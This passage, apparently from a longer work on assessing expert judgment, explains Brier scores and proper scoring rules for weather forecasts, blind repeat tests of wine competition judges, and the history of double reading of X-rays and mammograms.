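The difference between them is resolution, which is how far a forecaster's probabilities separate the wet days from the dry ones. To measure it, sort the forecasts into groups with the same stated probability. Let *n*ₖ be the number of days in a group, *p*ₖ the probability stated for them, *o*ₖ the share of them on which it rained, and *o* the share of all days on which it rained. The Brier score then equals

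Σ *n*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²/*n* − Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *o*)²/*n* + *o*(1 − *o*)

The first term measures miscalibration, so it is zero for both A and B. The second measures resolution, and higher resolution lowers the score. The third measures the uncertainty of the weather, which no forecaster can change.

Forecaster C shows how the terms interact. C picks out the same 20 days as B but is overconfident, saying 100% for those days and 0% for the rest.

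| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Resolution (subtracted) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

C is badly calibrated but still scores much better than A, who is perfectly calibrated. C's forecasts are also easier to correct. Someone with a record of them can read "100%" as 80% and "0%" as 5%, which gives B's forecasts. Nobody can turn A's forecasts into useful ones, because A gives the same probability before wet days and dry ones.

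Wilks uses a standard problem to show what such differences are worth to someone who has to act on a forecast. Suppose a builder can cover fresh concrete for $100 and loses $300 if it gets wet uncovered. Covering it saves money on average when the chance of rain is above one third ($100/$300). A builder who uses A's forecasts never covers the concrete and loses $6,000 in 100 days. A builder who uses B's or C's covers it on 20 days and leaves it uncovered on four days when it rains, for a total cost of $3,200.

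A second builder, who would lose $3,000 each time rain fell on uncovered concrete, should cover it whenever the chance of rain is above 3.3%. If the builder follows B's forecasts, he covers the concrete every day and pays $10,000. If he trusts C's "0%", he leaves it uncovered on 80 days, four of them wet, at a total cost of $14,000. Overconfident forecasts are most expensive for people who need to act on a small chance of rain.

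The uncertainty term also makes scores from different places hard to compare. A forecaster who always states the average rate scores 0.16 where it rains on a fifth of days, 0.25 where it rains on half of them, and 0.02 in a desert where it rains on one day in 50. A desert forecaster with no skill can have a better Brier score than an excellent one in a changeable climate. Meteorologists therefore often report a skill score, which is the percentage improvement over always stating the average rate. B's skill score is (0.16 − 0.07)/0.16, or 56%.

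### When honesty is the best policy

Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. He had seen forecasters "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to predict the weather.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is *q* but states *p*. The Brier score the forecaster should expect is

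*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term on the right does not depend on the forecast. The first is smallest, at zero, when *p* = *q*, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The logarithmic score is also proper. It gives a penalty of −log *p* if the event happens and −log(1 − *p*) if it does not, so the penalty is infinite when a forecaster calls an event impossible and it happens.

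Scores that look just as reasonable can fail this test. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, discuss the linear score, which averages the plain gaps between forecasts and outcomes without squaring them. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% can compare the two:

| Forecast stated | Expected linear score | Expected Brier score |
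|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Lower is better for both scores. Under the linear score, a forecaster does best by stating 100% if they believe the chance is above 50%, and 0% if they believe it is below 50%. A service that used this score would soon have forecasters who all sounded certain, and it would lose the information it wanted when it asked for probabilities.

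Forecasters can also choose their forecasts to raise the scores from the Finley affair. Suppose Finley had wanted only to improve his score and was deciding whether to forecast a tornado in one more district. Under the accuracy measure, he should have done so only if he thought the chance was above 50%. Under Peirce's score, a hit would have added 1/51 and a false alarm would have subtracted only 1/2,752, so a chance of 2% would have been enough. Under Gilbert's simple ratio, the threshold was about 19%. With the same beliefs about the weather, he would have issued very different numbers of warnings depending on the score.

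Jolliffe and Stephenson also prove that a proper score cannot give all unskilled forecasters the same mark, at least if it averages separate scores for each forecast. Where it rains on a fifth of days, always saying 20% scores 0.16 and always saying 50% scores 0.25, though neither forecaster knows anything about tomorrow. They suggest comparing a forecaster's score with the best score anyone could get without skill, because beating a worse unskilled forecaster is little evidence of skill.

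A proper score gives forecasters a reason to state the probabilities they believe only if they want a good score, and they have other concerns too. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Probability Forecasts*, surveyed National Weather Service forecasters in 1972 and received 689 replies to 1,015 questionnaires. About half of the respondents said their forecasts were affected by how they thought the public would interpret them. As a result, some moved their probabilities towards 0% or 100%, and others towards the local average.

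### How well calibrated forecasters were

Early results were poor. In a sample of 85 forecasts that Brier published, it rained only half the time when the forecaster had given a probability of 80% or more, and 40% of the time when the forecaster had given 60 to 79%. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale.

The Philadelphia office did much better in a trial from February 1963 to January 1965, just before the national programme. Stallard reports these results for forecasts made 12 to 24 hours ahead:

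| Stated chance of rain | Number of forecasts | How often it rained |
|---|---|---|
| over 90% | 18 | 89% |
| 90% | 41 | 83% |
| 80% | 35 | 80% |
| 70% | 32 | 69% |
| 60% | 61 | 61% |
| 50% | 23 | 52% |
| 40% | 49 | 37% |
| 30% | 68 | 33% |
| 20% | 157 | 19% |
| 10% | 198 | 10% |
| under 10% | 781 | 3% |

Part of this close match is luck. With only 23 forecasts of 50%, chance would often move the observed share by 10 percentage points. But the forecasters were close in every row. They had good resolution too, since more than half of their forecasts were below 10% and it rained after very few of those. Their Brier score was 0.09, compared with about 0.15 for always forecasting the long-run average of 22.5%. For forecasts 36 to 48 hours ahead, the score worsened to 0.12. At that range it rained after only five of 16 forecasts of 50%, and Stallard concluded that the average forecaster could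 not distinguish 10-point steps above 40%.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler then tested forecasters on less familiar questions. In St. Louis, from November 1972 to March 1973, 14 forecasters made 771 sets of forecasts for the metropolitan area. They gave the chance of rain at each of five gauges, the average chance across a network of 20 gauges, and the chance of rain at one or more of the 20. The mean of the average-chance forecasts, the kind the forecasters made every day, was within 0.2 percentage points of the observed frequency, which was about 23%.

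The same people's good calibration did not carry over to a closely related question about the same weather, the chance of rain somewhere in the area. They put it at 24% on average, but it rained somewhere 33% of the time. On 59 occasions they gave the whole area a lower chance of rain than one of the gauges inside it, which cannot be right. In the 1972 survey, about 36% of forecasters had said they preferred to define a rain probability as the chance of rain somewhere in the area, so many may have been unclear about how that differs from the chance of rain at a single gauge.

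In another experiment, in Denver, Murphy and Winkler asked two forecasters for temperature ranges that had a 50% and a 75% chance of containing the day's high or the night's low. The actual temperature fell inside the first range 45% of the time and inside the second 73% of the time. Two other forecasters had to use ranges 5 and 9 degrees Fahrenheit wide and state the chance that each would contain the temperature. They gave average probabilities of 60% and 80%, but the temperature fell inside the ranges only 46% and 66% of the time. It may be easier to choose a range for a given probability than to put a probability on a given range. But each group had only two people, so the second pair may simply have been more overconfident.

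Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from these and other American results that forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities for both rain and temperature. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, report that the National Weather Service rain forecasts in Murphy and Winkler's sample had a skill score of about 31%, averaged over all lead times.

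In questionnaires, the forecasters said that they looked at various sources of information, but the order in which they did so and the weight they gave each source varied with the forecaster and the weather situation. Murphy and Winkler wrote that little if anything was known about how a forecaster combined the information into a probability. The weather service could still find out how far to trust these tacit judgments by comparing a few hundred forecasts with rain gauge readings.

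### Forecasters and statistical guidance

By the early 1970s forecasters were competing with a method that was fully written down. The weather service ran a physical model of the atmosphere on a computer and used past records to work out how often rain had followed each kind of model output. It sent the resulting probabilities to local offices as guidance.

In their third experiment, Murphy and Winkler asked nine forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle to state a probability of rain after studying everything except the guidance. The forecasters then looked at the guidance and could revise their probabilities. On average they moved about a fifth of the way towards it, so a forecaster who had said 40% when the guidance was 60% would typically end up at about 44%.

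Whether they should have moved further depended on the place. In Great Falls the guidance scored slightly better than the forecasters, while in Seattle the forecasters scored better, partly because the guidance there overstated the chance of rain. Murphy and Winkler acknowledged that the experiment probably understates how much forecasters used the guidance in normal work, because the forecasters saw it only after making up their minds.

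The National Weather Service has compared its local forecasters with the guidance since 1966. Dallavalle and Dagostaro, in *Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output*, reviewed the results up to 2004 for 80 places. The local forecasters' rain probabilities were generally better, but in three of the last seasons studied, the guidance was better for 36 to 48 hours ahead. Both the local forecasts and the guidance had improved so much that local rain forecasts for the second day were about as skilful as those for the first day had been 20 years earlier.

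The forecasters could read the guidance before issuing their own figures, so their scores include whatever they learned from it, and the two sets of forecasts are not independent. A forecaster who merely copied the guidance would have tied with it. The comparison therefore measures how much a local forecaster added to the guidance, which is what an employer paying for both would want to know.

### A commercial forecaster's rain probabilities

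The Weather Channel, an American television network, published its own probabilities of rain. Bickel and Kim collected about 169,000 of them for 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006 and checked them against official hourly records.

Most same-day forecasts of 40% or more were reliable, but the low ones were badly wrong. The website gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained only 5.5% of those times. Same-day forecasts averaged 23%, while the actual frequency of rain was 18%.

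The overall score does not show which forecasts were unreliable. The skill score for same-day forecasts was about 36%, with 44% in the cooler half of the year and 22.5% in the warmer half. The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts were worse in both seasons than those in an earlier study by Murphy and Winkler, which had found 57% and 37%. By the formula for miscalibration, the error in the 20% forecasts added only about 0.006 to a Brier score of 0.095. Someone planning an outdoor wedding would have cared about the difference between a 20% and a 5.5% chance of rain, and would have needed the calibration table to see it.

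Bickel and Kim suspected the editing software. The Weather Channel's meteorologists edited a forecast by changing its description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the percentages to fit. The program appeared to treat all probabilities below 30% as nearly equivalent, because they all counted as dry.

A commercial motive could produce the same pattern, though Bickel and Kim do not discuss one. People may blame the forecaster if they get wet after reading "5%", but they rarely complain about carrying an umbrella unnecessarily after reading "20%". A company that depends on its audience therefore has a reason to exaggerate small chances of rain, and a proper score doesn't remove that reason unless someone's pay or reputation depends on the score. We cannot distinguish this explanation from the software one with these data, since both would affect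 the forecasts that people had edited.

The forecasts for eight and nine days ahead, which people rarely edited, also had problems. The website gave a 60% chance of rain in almost a quarter of its eight-day forecasts and almost never gave 50%. The skill scores were −12% for eight days ahead and −8% for nine, so users would have done better with the season's average rate of rain.

### Rare events and disasters

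Scoring probabilities requires many forecasts. Wilks describes Epstein's 1966 calculation of how far to trust the new rain probabilities. Before seeing any results, Epstein would have taken a forecast of 50% to mean a chance anywhere from about 20% to 80%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Ten such forecasts, five of them followed by rain, would have reduced the standard deviation only to 11 points. Rain forecasters soon make far more than ten forecasts. American forecasters issued about 12,000 checkable rain probabilities in half of 1980. *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984) describes the field as unique in having such large sets of evaluated forecasts.

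Forecasts of rare events provide far less evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a tornado in a district at 1 in 1,000 every day, when it is really 1 in 300. There is about a 30% chance that a year will pass without a tornado, and the forecaster's record will look excellent. Even over many years, the mistake would barely change the Brier score. Understating the risk more than threefold raises the expected score by (1/300 − 1/1,000)², or about 0.000005. Saying 60% when the chance of rain is 50% raises it by 0.01, nearly 2,000 times as much. The logarithmic score is more sensitive to errors in small probabilities, but a record with few or no tornadoes would still provide little evidence.

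People also tend to look up old forecasts only after a disaster. Someone who reviewed only the 51 cases in which a tornado struck one of Finley's districts would have found that he had forecast 28 of them, or 55%, but would not have seen his 72 false alarms. A forecaster who predicted a tornado in every district every time would have escaped blame in all 51 cases, despite raising 2,752 false alarms. Forecasters who expect to be judged this way have good reason to warn too often.

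Such inquiries are also unfair to forecasters who state probabilities. Forecaster B gave a 5% chance of rain on 80 days, and it rained on four of them. Someone who examined only those four would conclude that B had wrongly dismissed the risk every time. Counting the 76 dry days as well shows that 5% was the right figure.

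## Giving wine judges the same wine twice

Wine competitions have no correct answers to compare scores against, so they can't measure their judges' accuracy or give them Brier scores. They can still measure repeatability by serving judges the same wine in two glasses hidden among other wines.

### Three glasses from one bottle

Robert Hodgson, a retired professor of oceanography and statistics who owned a small winery in northern California, started the best-known test of this kind. His wines sometimes won a gold medal at one competition and nothing at another, and he suspected that judges could not score the same wine consistently. According to Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards*, he convinced the chief judge of the California State Fair's commercial wine competition to investigate.

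The chief judge, G. M. Pucilowski, later explained the method in *Observations on Judging & Tasting Wines for 40+ Years* (2019). The organisers picked four wines at random for each panel. Volunteers poured every judge three glasses of each wine from a single bottle, so differences between bottles could not explain differences between scores. They put the three glasses in random order in the same flight, a group of wines that judges taste together. One glass, the "mother", could win a medal, and the other two were "ghosts". The judges knew that the fair was testing them but not how.

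Judges scored each flight in silence, then compared scores with the rest of the panel and could change their own. Only the first score is a good measure of a judge's own repeatability, since the second also reflects what colleagues said.

*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports the results for 2005 to 2008. Each year the fair tested 65 to 70 judges, in panels of four, with flights of 30 wines that included the hidden triplicates. About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The NZ Herald gives the example of a judge who scored a wine 90, then 86 a few minutes later, then 94.

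These differences decided medals. One Chardonnay won a double gold, which usually means that every judge on the panel gave it a gold. The same judges gave two other glasses of the same wine average scores of silver minus and bronze plus, but the wine kept its double gold because those scores didn't count.

Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. Faults such as a smell of vinegar may be easier to recognise than excellence, as Pucilowski thought. But the scale could also explain some of the pattern. Judges could add a plus or minus to a medal but not to "no award", so a judge who disliked one glass slightly more than another would still have given both the same verdict.

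An analysis of variance suggested that only about half of the panels had based their awards solely on the wine. This method separates differences between wines from other influences on the scores, such as some judges marking more harshly than others.

Pucilowski concluded that there were no "Super Judges", because nobody finished in the top 15% for consistency year after year. But even a judge good enough to have a 60% chance of finishing there each year would have less than a 2% chance of doing so eight years running, and each year's result rested on only four wines. Judges in the bottom 15%, however, tended to be there every year, which is hard to explain by bad luck. The fair could therefore have used its test to decide which judges to drop, but hardly to identify the best one.

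### Gold medals at 13 competitions

*An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (Hodgson, 2009) then examined whether competitions agreed with one another, using 2003 results for more than 4,000 wines. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47% won at least one gold medal. Of those gold medallists, 84% received no award in at least one other competition.

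The 84% makes competitions look more inconsistent than they are, because a wine that enters many competitions has many chances to fail. Hodgson told the Los Angeles Times (*Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*) that among wines that entered five competitions and won at least one gold, about 75% got no award in at least one of the others. That would happen if each of the other four competitions independently gave a wine no award 29% of the time (1 − 0.71⁴ ≈ 0.75). So a gold medallist may have won an award at roughly 70% of its other competitions.

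Hodgson's comparison with chance is more informative. Suppose that every wine has a 9% chance of a gold at every competition. The formula for a chick sexer's errors then gives the chance of winning each possible number of golds in five competitions. The middle column below shows the resulting numbers for the 375 wines that entered exactly five. The beer blog Beervana (2009) quotes these numbers from Hodgson's paper. The right-hand column shows what the numbers would be if half the wines had an 18% chance each time and the other half had none.

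| Gold medals won | Every wine has a 9% chance | Half have 18%, half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 234 | 257 |
| 1 | 116 | 76 |
| 2 | 23 | 33 |
| 3 or more | 2 | 8 |

Hodgson wrote that the actual numbers closely matched those in the middle column. If the competitions had been picking the same excellent wines, more wines would have won several golds and fewer would have won exactly one.

He concluded that chance alone could explain the gold medals. But some wines could still have had a better chance than others. If half had a 12% chance of gold at each competition and half had 6%, the expected numbers of wines with zero, one, two and three golds would be 237, 111, 24 and 3. With only 375 wines, nobody could distinguish those results from the ones expected if every wine had the same chance.

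A winery can improve its chance of a gold medal by entering more competitions. A wine with a 9% chance of gold at each competition has a 71% chance of winning at least one gold if it enters all 13. Entering them all would cost $975 at the $75 fee that the Los Angeles County Fair charged in 2009.

### How inconsistency limits accuracy

Researchers often measure repeatability as the correlation between a judge's first and second scores for the same wines. A correlation of 1 means the first scores predict the second perfectly, and 0 means they don't help at all. In a 2012 review, Robert Ashton put the average for experienced wine judges at about 0.5, lower than in most of the other fields he compared them with, which included medicine and meteorology.

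A repeatability of 0.5 limits how accurate a judge can be, even though nobody knows the true quality of the wines. Suppose that each score is the judge's settled opinion of the wine plus a random error that differs from glass to glass. Repeatability, *r*, is then the share of the variance in the scores that comes from the settled opinion. The correlation between a single score and true quality is

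√*r* × (the correlation between the settled opinion and true quality)

The second factor cannot exceed 1, so the result cannot exceed √*r*. With *r* = 0.5, the ceiling is about 0.71, which a judge reaches only if the settled opinion correlates perfectly with true quality. If that correlation is 0.6, a single score correlates with true quality at only 0.42. The same ceiling applies to any stand-in for quality that the judge's random errors do not affect, such as a later auction price.

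Averaging several tastings raises the ceiling because random errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910, gives the repeatability of an average of *k* tastings:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For a judge with a repeatability of 0.5, it gives:

| Tastings averaged | Repeatability | Highest possible correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
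| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Most of the benefit of repeat tastings comes from the first few. In *Disentangling Wine Judges' Consensus, Idiosyncratic, and Random Expressions of Quality or Preference* (2017), Jeffrey Bodington used blind repeats to show that competitions award medals based on just one of the scores a judge might have given a wine. Medals based on each judge's average score would have gone to different wines.

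The formula works only if the errors are independent. If a tired judge tastes four glasses in the same afternoon, tiredness may skew all four scores in the same direction, and averaging them will not remove that error.

Competitions average over judges more often than over repeated tastings. If *r* is the correlation between different judges' scores, the same formula predicts how closely a panel's average scores would correlate with those of a similar panel. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) presents 2019 State Fair data in which most correlations between pairs of judges were between 0.3 and 0.7. With four judges per panel, the two panels' averages would correlate at 0.63 if individual judges' scores correlated at 0.3, and at 0.90 if they correlated at 0.7. Both figures may be too high for panels at different competitions, because judges who taste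 the same wines in the same order may share some errors.

### Judges who repeat themselves and tell nothing apart

A judge who gives every wine 85 points never contradicts a previous score, but is useless to anyone choosing between wines. Pucilowski knew judges a little like this, who gave only bronzes and silvers. He warned newcomers that such judges will always be close to the rest of the panel and never look wrong, but he considered the habit a mark of a poor judge.

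In 2003 the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure that would expose such judges. Good judgment, they argued, requires people to respond differently to different things (discrimination) and similarly to the same thing (consistency). Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, named partly after the statistician William Cochran, divides one by the other:

index = discrimination / inconsistency

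Discrimination is usually the variance between a judge's average scores for different wines, multiplied by the number of glasses of each. Inconsistency is the variance between scores for the same wine. An invented example with two glasses each of four wines shows how it works:

| | Wine 1 | Wine 2 | Wine 3 | Wine 4 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious judge | 85, 86 | 85, 85 | 86, 85 | 85, 85 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
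| Bold judge | 80, 84 | 86, 82 | 88, 92 | 95, 91 | 52.5 | 8 | 6.6 |

The cautious judge never changes a score by more than one point, while the bold judge changes every score by four. The bold judge's index is still nearly ten times as high, because that judge's scores differ much more between wines than between glasses of the same wine. Eight glasses are too few for a real test, however. Someone who scored at random would get an index of 6.6 or more about one time in 20.

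With two glasses of each wine, an index of *F* corresponds to a repeatability, measured as a correlation, of about (*F* − 1)/(*F* + 1), so Ashton's average of 0.5 corresponds to an index of 3. A correlation takes account of whether a judge tells the wines apart, but the share of scores that stay within one medal group does not. The judge who gives every wine 85 ranks first by that measure because the scores never change.

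Researchers have tested whether the index identifies people who do well on tasks with correct answers. Twelve experienced golfers putted at a target from several distances, and the researchers calculated the index from how far each ball rolled, ignoring whether it went near the target. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.68 with the golfers' ranking by accuracy. Ranking them by how close they came to the group's average distance raised the correlation to 0.89. But the golfers all had the same target, so this result may not apply to wine judges, who may disagree about what makes a wine good.

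A judge could also score high on the index without tasting anything. Giving high marks to dark wines and low marks to pale ones would discriminate well between wines and produce consistent scores. The index also doesn't always separate experts from beginners. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios. The three groups' scores on the index did not differ significantly, and pilots with more flying experience did not score higher. Either experience had not improved the pilots' judgment of these risks or the index could not detect the improvement, and it is hard to tell which without correct answers to compare the ratings against.

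*Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters* (Gawel and Godden, 2008), the largest study of wine tasters' consistency, analysed scores from 571 people, three quarters of them winemakers, who took an advanced course at the Australian Wine Research Institute over 15 years. They tasted large flights of wine that contained hidden duplicates and scored overall quality out of 20. About two thirds of the tasters had a statistically significant correlation between their two sets of scores for red wines, but only half did for whites. Gawel and Godden suggested that the tasters may have used the colour of red wines as a clue to quality. Colour can be a reasonable clue, since earlier research had linked deeper colour with flavour, but using it would make tasters more consistent without showing that they could taste the difference between wines.

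Most of the Australian tasters spread their scores, so their consistency did not come from giving every wine much the same mark. Combining three tasters' scores made the results more consistent for reds, but the benefit for whites was less clear.

These results look better than the State Fair's, partly because the standards were different. A statistically significant correlation shows only that a taster did better than chance. Rating three glasses of the same wine within one medal group is much harder, so a taster could easily meet the first standard and fail the second.

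### Accrediting judges

In *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (2013), Hodgson and the statistician Jing Cao turn blind repeats into a formal test. They assume that an expert should give similar awards to identical wines. "Similar" can mean the same award or awards within a chosen number of steps on the scale from no award to gold. For each definition, they calculate how likely a judge would be to pass by chance.

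Suppose, to simplify, that there are four possible awards and that a judge passes the test for a wine if all three glasses of it get awards no more than one step apart. Someone who chose awards at random would pass with 22 of the 64 possible combinations, or 34% of the time. An examiner who tested judges on four wines and required a pass for all four would let through only 1.4% of people who were guessing, but one who allowed a single failure would let through 12%.

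When Hodgson and Cao applied their test to results from a major competition, few judges passed, and many of those who failed had spent long careers in the wine industry. But a judge who gave every wine a silver would also rate the same wine consistently, so an accreditation scheme would have to check whether judges can tell different wines apart as well.

To assess judges under normal competition conditions, without special flights, Bodington (2021), in *Rate the Raters*, compared the ratings of 54 judges who had assessed 2,811 wines at a commercial competition. Most judges' ratings correlated strongly and positively with their colleagues' ratings, but he could not distinguish about 10% of the judges' ratings from random numbers. This method measures agreement, so it has the weakness that made Reader C look bad in the invented X-ray example. A judge with unusual but steady tastes could appear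 to be guessing. Blind repeats would help to distinguish such a judge from one who is guessing, so the two methods are more useful together.

The State Fair kept up its tests for eight to ten years. It limited flights with hidden repeats to about 12 wines, and at one time it required judges to pass a qualification exam that tested consistency, but it has since dropped the exam. Pucilowski now recommends a mentoring programme in which beginners find out whether they can last a whole day and get on with their panel. Bodington reports that a few competitions do test judges, and he described a programme to monitor the 10% whose ratings looked random.

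Competitions have little financial reason to go further. At $75 an entry, the Los Angeles County Fair's 3,600 wines would have brought in $270,000 in 2009. Pucilowski writes that no competition wants to be a "medal factory", but admits that wineries enter to win medals and that this is where the money is.

### Objections to Hodgson's findings

Hodgson's papers angered winery owners and many competition organisers. Robert Small, chairman of the Los Angeles County Fair's competition, called the idea that medals were all chance "hogwash", and said that his competition chose people skilled at judging wine. But many of the judges who failed Hodgson and Cao's test had experience and standing in the industry.

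Joe Roberts, a wine blogger, objected that Hodgson had mixed good competitions with bad ones. A gold medal from a well-run competition might mean something, he said, but look random when pooled with results from the others. This is a fair criticism of the 2009 study, because if only one of the 13 competitions could recognise excellent wines, the other 12 would not confirm its choices. A competition could answer the criticism by publishing the results of its own blind repeats, as the State Fair did. Until then, as Roberts acknowledged, consumers cannot tell which competitions are better.

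Charles Metcalfe, a co-chairman of the International Wine Challenge in Britain, defended his competition in the comments on Jamie Goode's *Are wine competitions reliable?* (2009). He said that its panels discuss every wine before scoring it, flights never exceed 15 wines, and judges taste every medal winner at least three times. Goode, a panel chair there, had some confidence that Hodgson's findings would not apply. The Spearman-Brown formula shows that repeated tasting should make the results more reliable if the later tasters form their own opinions. The effect of discussion is harder to assess, because it can lead judges to agree on a wrong verdict. Pucilowski told State Fair judges that never changing a score was a sure way not to be invited back, so judges there were partly expected to agree after a discussion. A reader of Goode's blog suggested entering the same wine two or three times,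 which would test the procedure directly.

Hodgson thought that some experts might have exceptional abilities when tasting alone, but that judging 100 wines was "beyond human ability". Hildegarde Heymann, a sensory scientist at the University of California, Davis, blamed judges' inconsistency on a lack of training in sensory perception. A competition could test the first explanation by hiding repeated wines early and late in the day, and the second by comparing judges before and after training.

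A more fundamental defence of the judges is that two glasses of the same wine may really taste different, so a judge who scores them differently may be reporting accurately. A dry, acidic wine can seem refreshing after several sweet ones. Bodington's 2023 review also describes effects of fatigue, meal breaks, temperature, glassware and exposure to air, which lets alcohol and other compounds evaporate. In one experiment he cites, knowledgeable tasters were more likely than others to favour a wine because of its place in the tasting order.

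This may excuse the judge, but a medal is meant to inform buyers about the wine in the bottle, and they will not drink it after the same eight wines the judge had just tasted. For them, an effect of tasting order is as much an error as a lapse of attention. But it suggests a different remedy. Giving each judge the wines in a different order would let much of the effect cancel out in the panel's average, whereas replacing the judges would not remove it.

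Blind repeats also miss influences that affect every glass alike. The State Fair once told judges which region the wines came from. A panel that knew it was tasting Cabernet Sauvignon from Napa Valley, California's most famous wine region, complained that the wines were not good enough for Napa and gave none of the 30 to 40 entries a gold medal. Blind repeats would not have revealed this bias, because the judges would have held both glasses to the same standard for Napa. Pucilowski stopped telling judges the region.

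## Second readers in radiology

Hospitals, unlike wine competitions, often learn eventually whether a reading was correct, but they have to act long before then. A second reader gives them some evidence in the meantime. If two radiologists disagree about whether an image shows disease, someone can look again before the patient gets the result.

### The film comparison of 1947

Radiologists discovered by accident how often they disagreed. During the Second World War, the United States took huge numbers of chest X-rays, mainly to look for tuberculosis. The Veterans Administration kept at least two for each soldier, one taken when he joined and one when he left. It wanted to know which type of film worked best in mass surveys, where readers usually had to decide from a single small picture. A team of radiologists, lung specialists and a statistician compared 35-mm film, 4-by-10-inch stereoscopic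 film, and full-size images on paper and celluloid, with five readers judging the images.

The team reported in 1947 that no type of film was clearly better than the others, not even the expensive celluloid that hospitals used, and that the readers differed from one another more than the films did. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) quotes the team's advice that at least two people should read every survey film independently.

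Henry Garland, a radiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, followed this up over the next decade. He reported that experienced radiologists missed about 30% of the films that showed signs of disease and saw disease in about 2% of those that did not. On a second reading, they contradicted themselves about 20% of the time. The 20% figure must come from sets with unusually many diseased chests, or from counting only the films that somebody had thought suspicious. Most chests in an ordinary survey are healthy, and readers who raise false alarms on only 2% of healthy chests can change their verdict on at most 4% of them.

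Garland also explained why radiologists could make so many errors without noticing. Suppose ten films out of 100 show disease, and a reader misses three of them and raises two false alarms. The reader is wrong on only five films in 100, but has missed 30% of the patients the survey was meant to find. Finley's critics had made much the same point about his tornado forecasts.

Many radiologists did not welcome Garland's findings. A well-known professor told him that he hoped the studies would stop because they were "so morale-disturbing". Others replied that they would do better in their everyday work. But experience did not seem to solve the problem. Lysen describes a test in which very experienced radiologists read the same survey films more than once and remained as inconsistent as before. In Britain, readers could not agree on which coal miners' X-rays showed enough lung disease to qualify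 the miners for compensation.

In 1950 the biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy tested a remedy he called dual reading. A colleague, or the same reader on a later occasion, read each film again without reference to the first reading. Yerushalmy found that this reduced errors, although the second reading could have added enough false alarms to do more harm than good. He also argued that dual reading would pay for itself, because missing a case cost far more than reading a film twice. Most later studies in other countries reached the same conclusions.

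### Why dual reading did not catch on

Few hospitals took the advice. In 1955 two British radiologists complained in *The Lancet* that their country was still neglecting second readings nearly nine years after the first paper on the problem. Denmark's tuberculosis programme, which routinely used dual reading, seems to have been an exception.

Lysen suggests several reasons but acknowledges that they are partly speculative. The most obvious is that a second reading could almost double the work. As late as 1969, the American radiologist William Tuddenham wrote that the procedure had never seemed economically feasible in routine practice.

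Cheaper readers could have done some of the work, but using them threatened radiologists' professional status. In 1955 the Dutch tuberculosis researcher W. A. Griep found that, with dual reading, two inexperienced readers could do as well as two experienced ones. Laboratories that screened for cervical cancer were training a mostly female workforce to look for suspicious cells under the microscope. Radiologists, however, continued to insist that only medical specialists should interpret X-rays.

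The third reason, to which Lysen gives most weight, is that dual reading worked better in experiments than in practice. Around 1960, researchers at Britain's National Coal Board, who were planning to X-ray miners at 25 collieries, proposed that one medical officer read each film twice and another read it once. They assumed in their statistics that the readings were independent, but the doctors tended to remember films, especially the doubtful ones, even several months later. The second reading was therefore least independent for the films that most needed a fresh opinion. The researchers began to study joint discussion instead, which seemed to reduce inconsistencies more than separate readings did. Lysen points out that radiologists had already been holding such discussions informally.

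Memory is a good reason not to ask the same doctor twice, but workload and status seem to better explain why hospitals made so little use of a second doctor. The later history of breast screening supports this, because England was able to double-read its mammograms partly by training people who were not doctors.

### Europe and the United States

In England, two trained readers examine every screening mammogram. PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016) credits the policy of promoting radiographers, the staff who take the images, with making this possible. The policy also gave the programme enough capacity to raise the upper age limit for screening from 64 to 70. According to DOTmed, a study found that trained radiographers who double-read mammograms did as well as radiologists in key areas.

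The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) suggest that screening programmes use two readers and have a procedure for resolving disagreements, and the Commission was still giving this advice in July 2026. Double reading is also routine outside breast screening in some places. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* describes a Japanese health service where two physicians interpreted each of 320,329 chest X-rays, as the country's lung cancer screening guidelines require.

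American hospitals mostly rely on one reader, partly because they would have to pay for a second themselves. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Even experts benefit from double reading* (2004), Daniel Kopans, a radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, said that nobody in the United States reimbursed a second reading and that it was not the standard of care.

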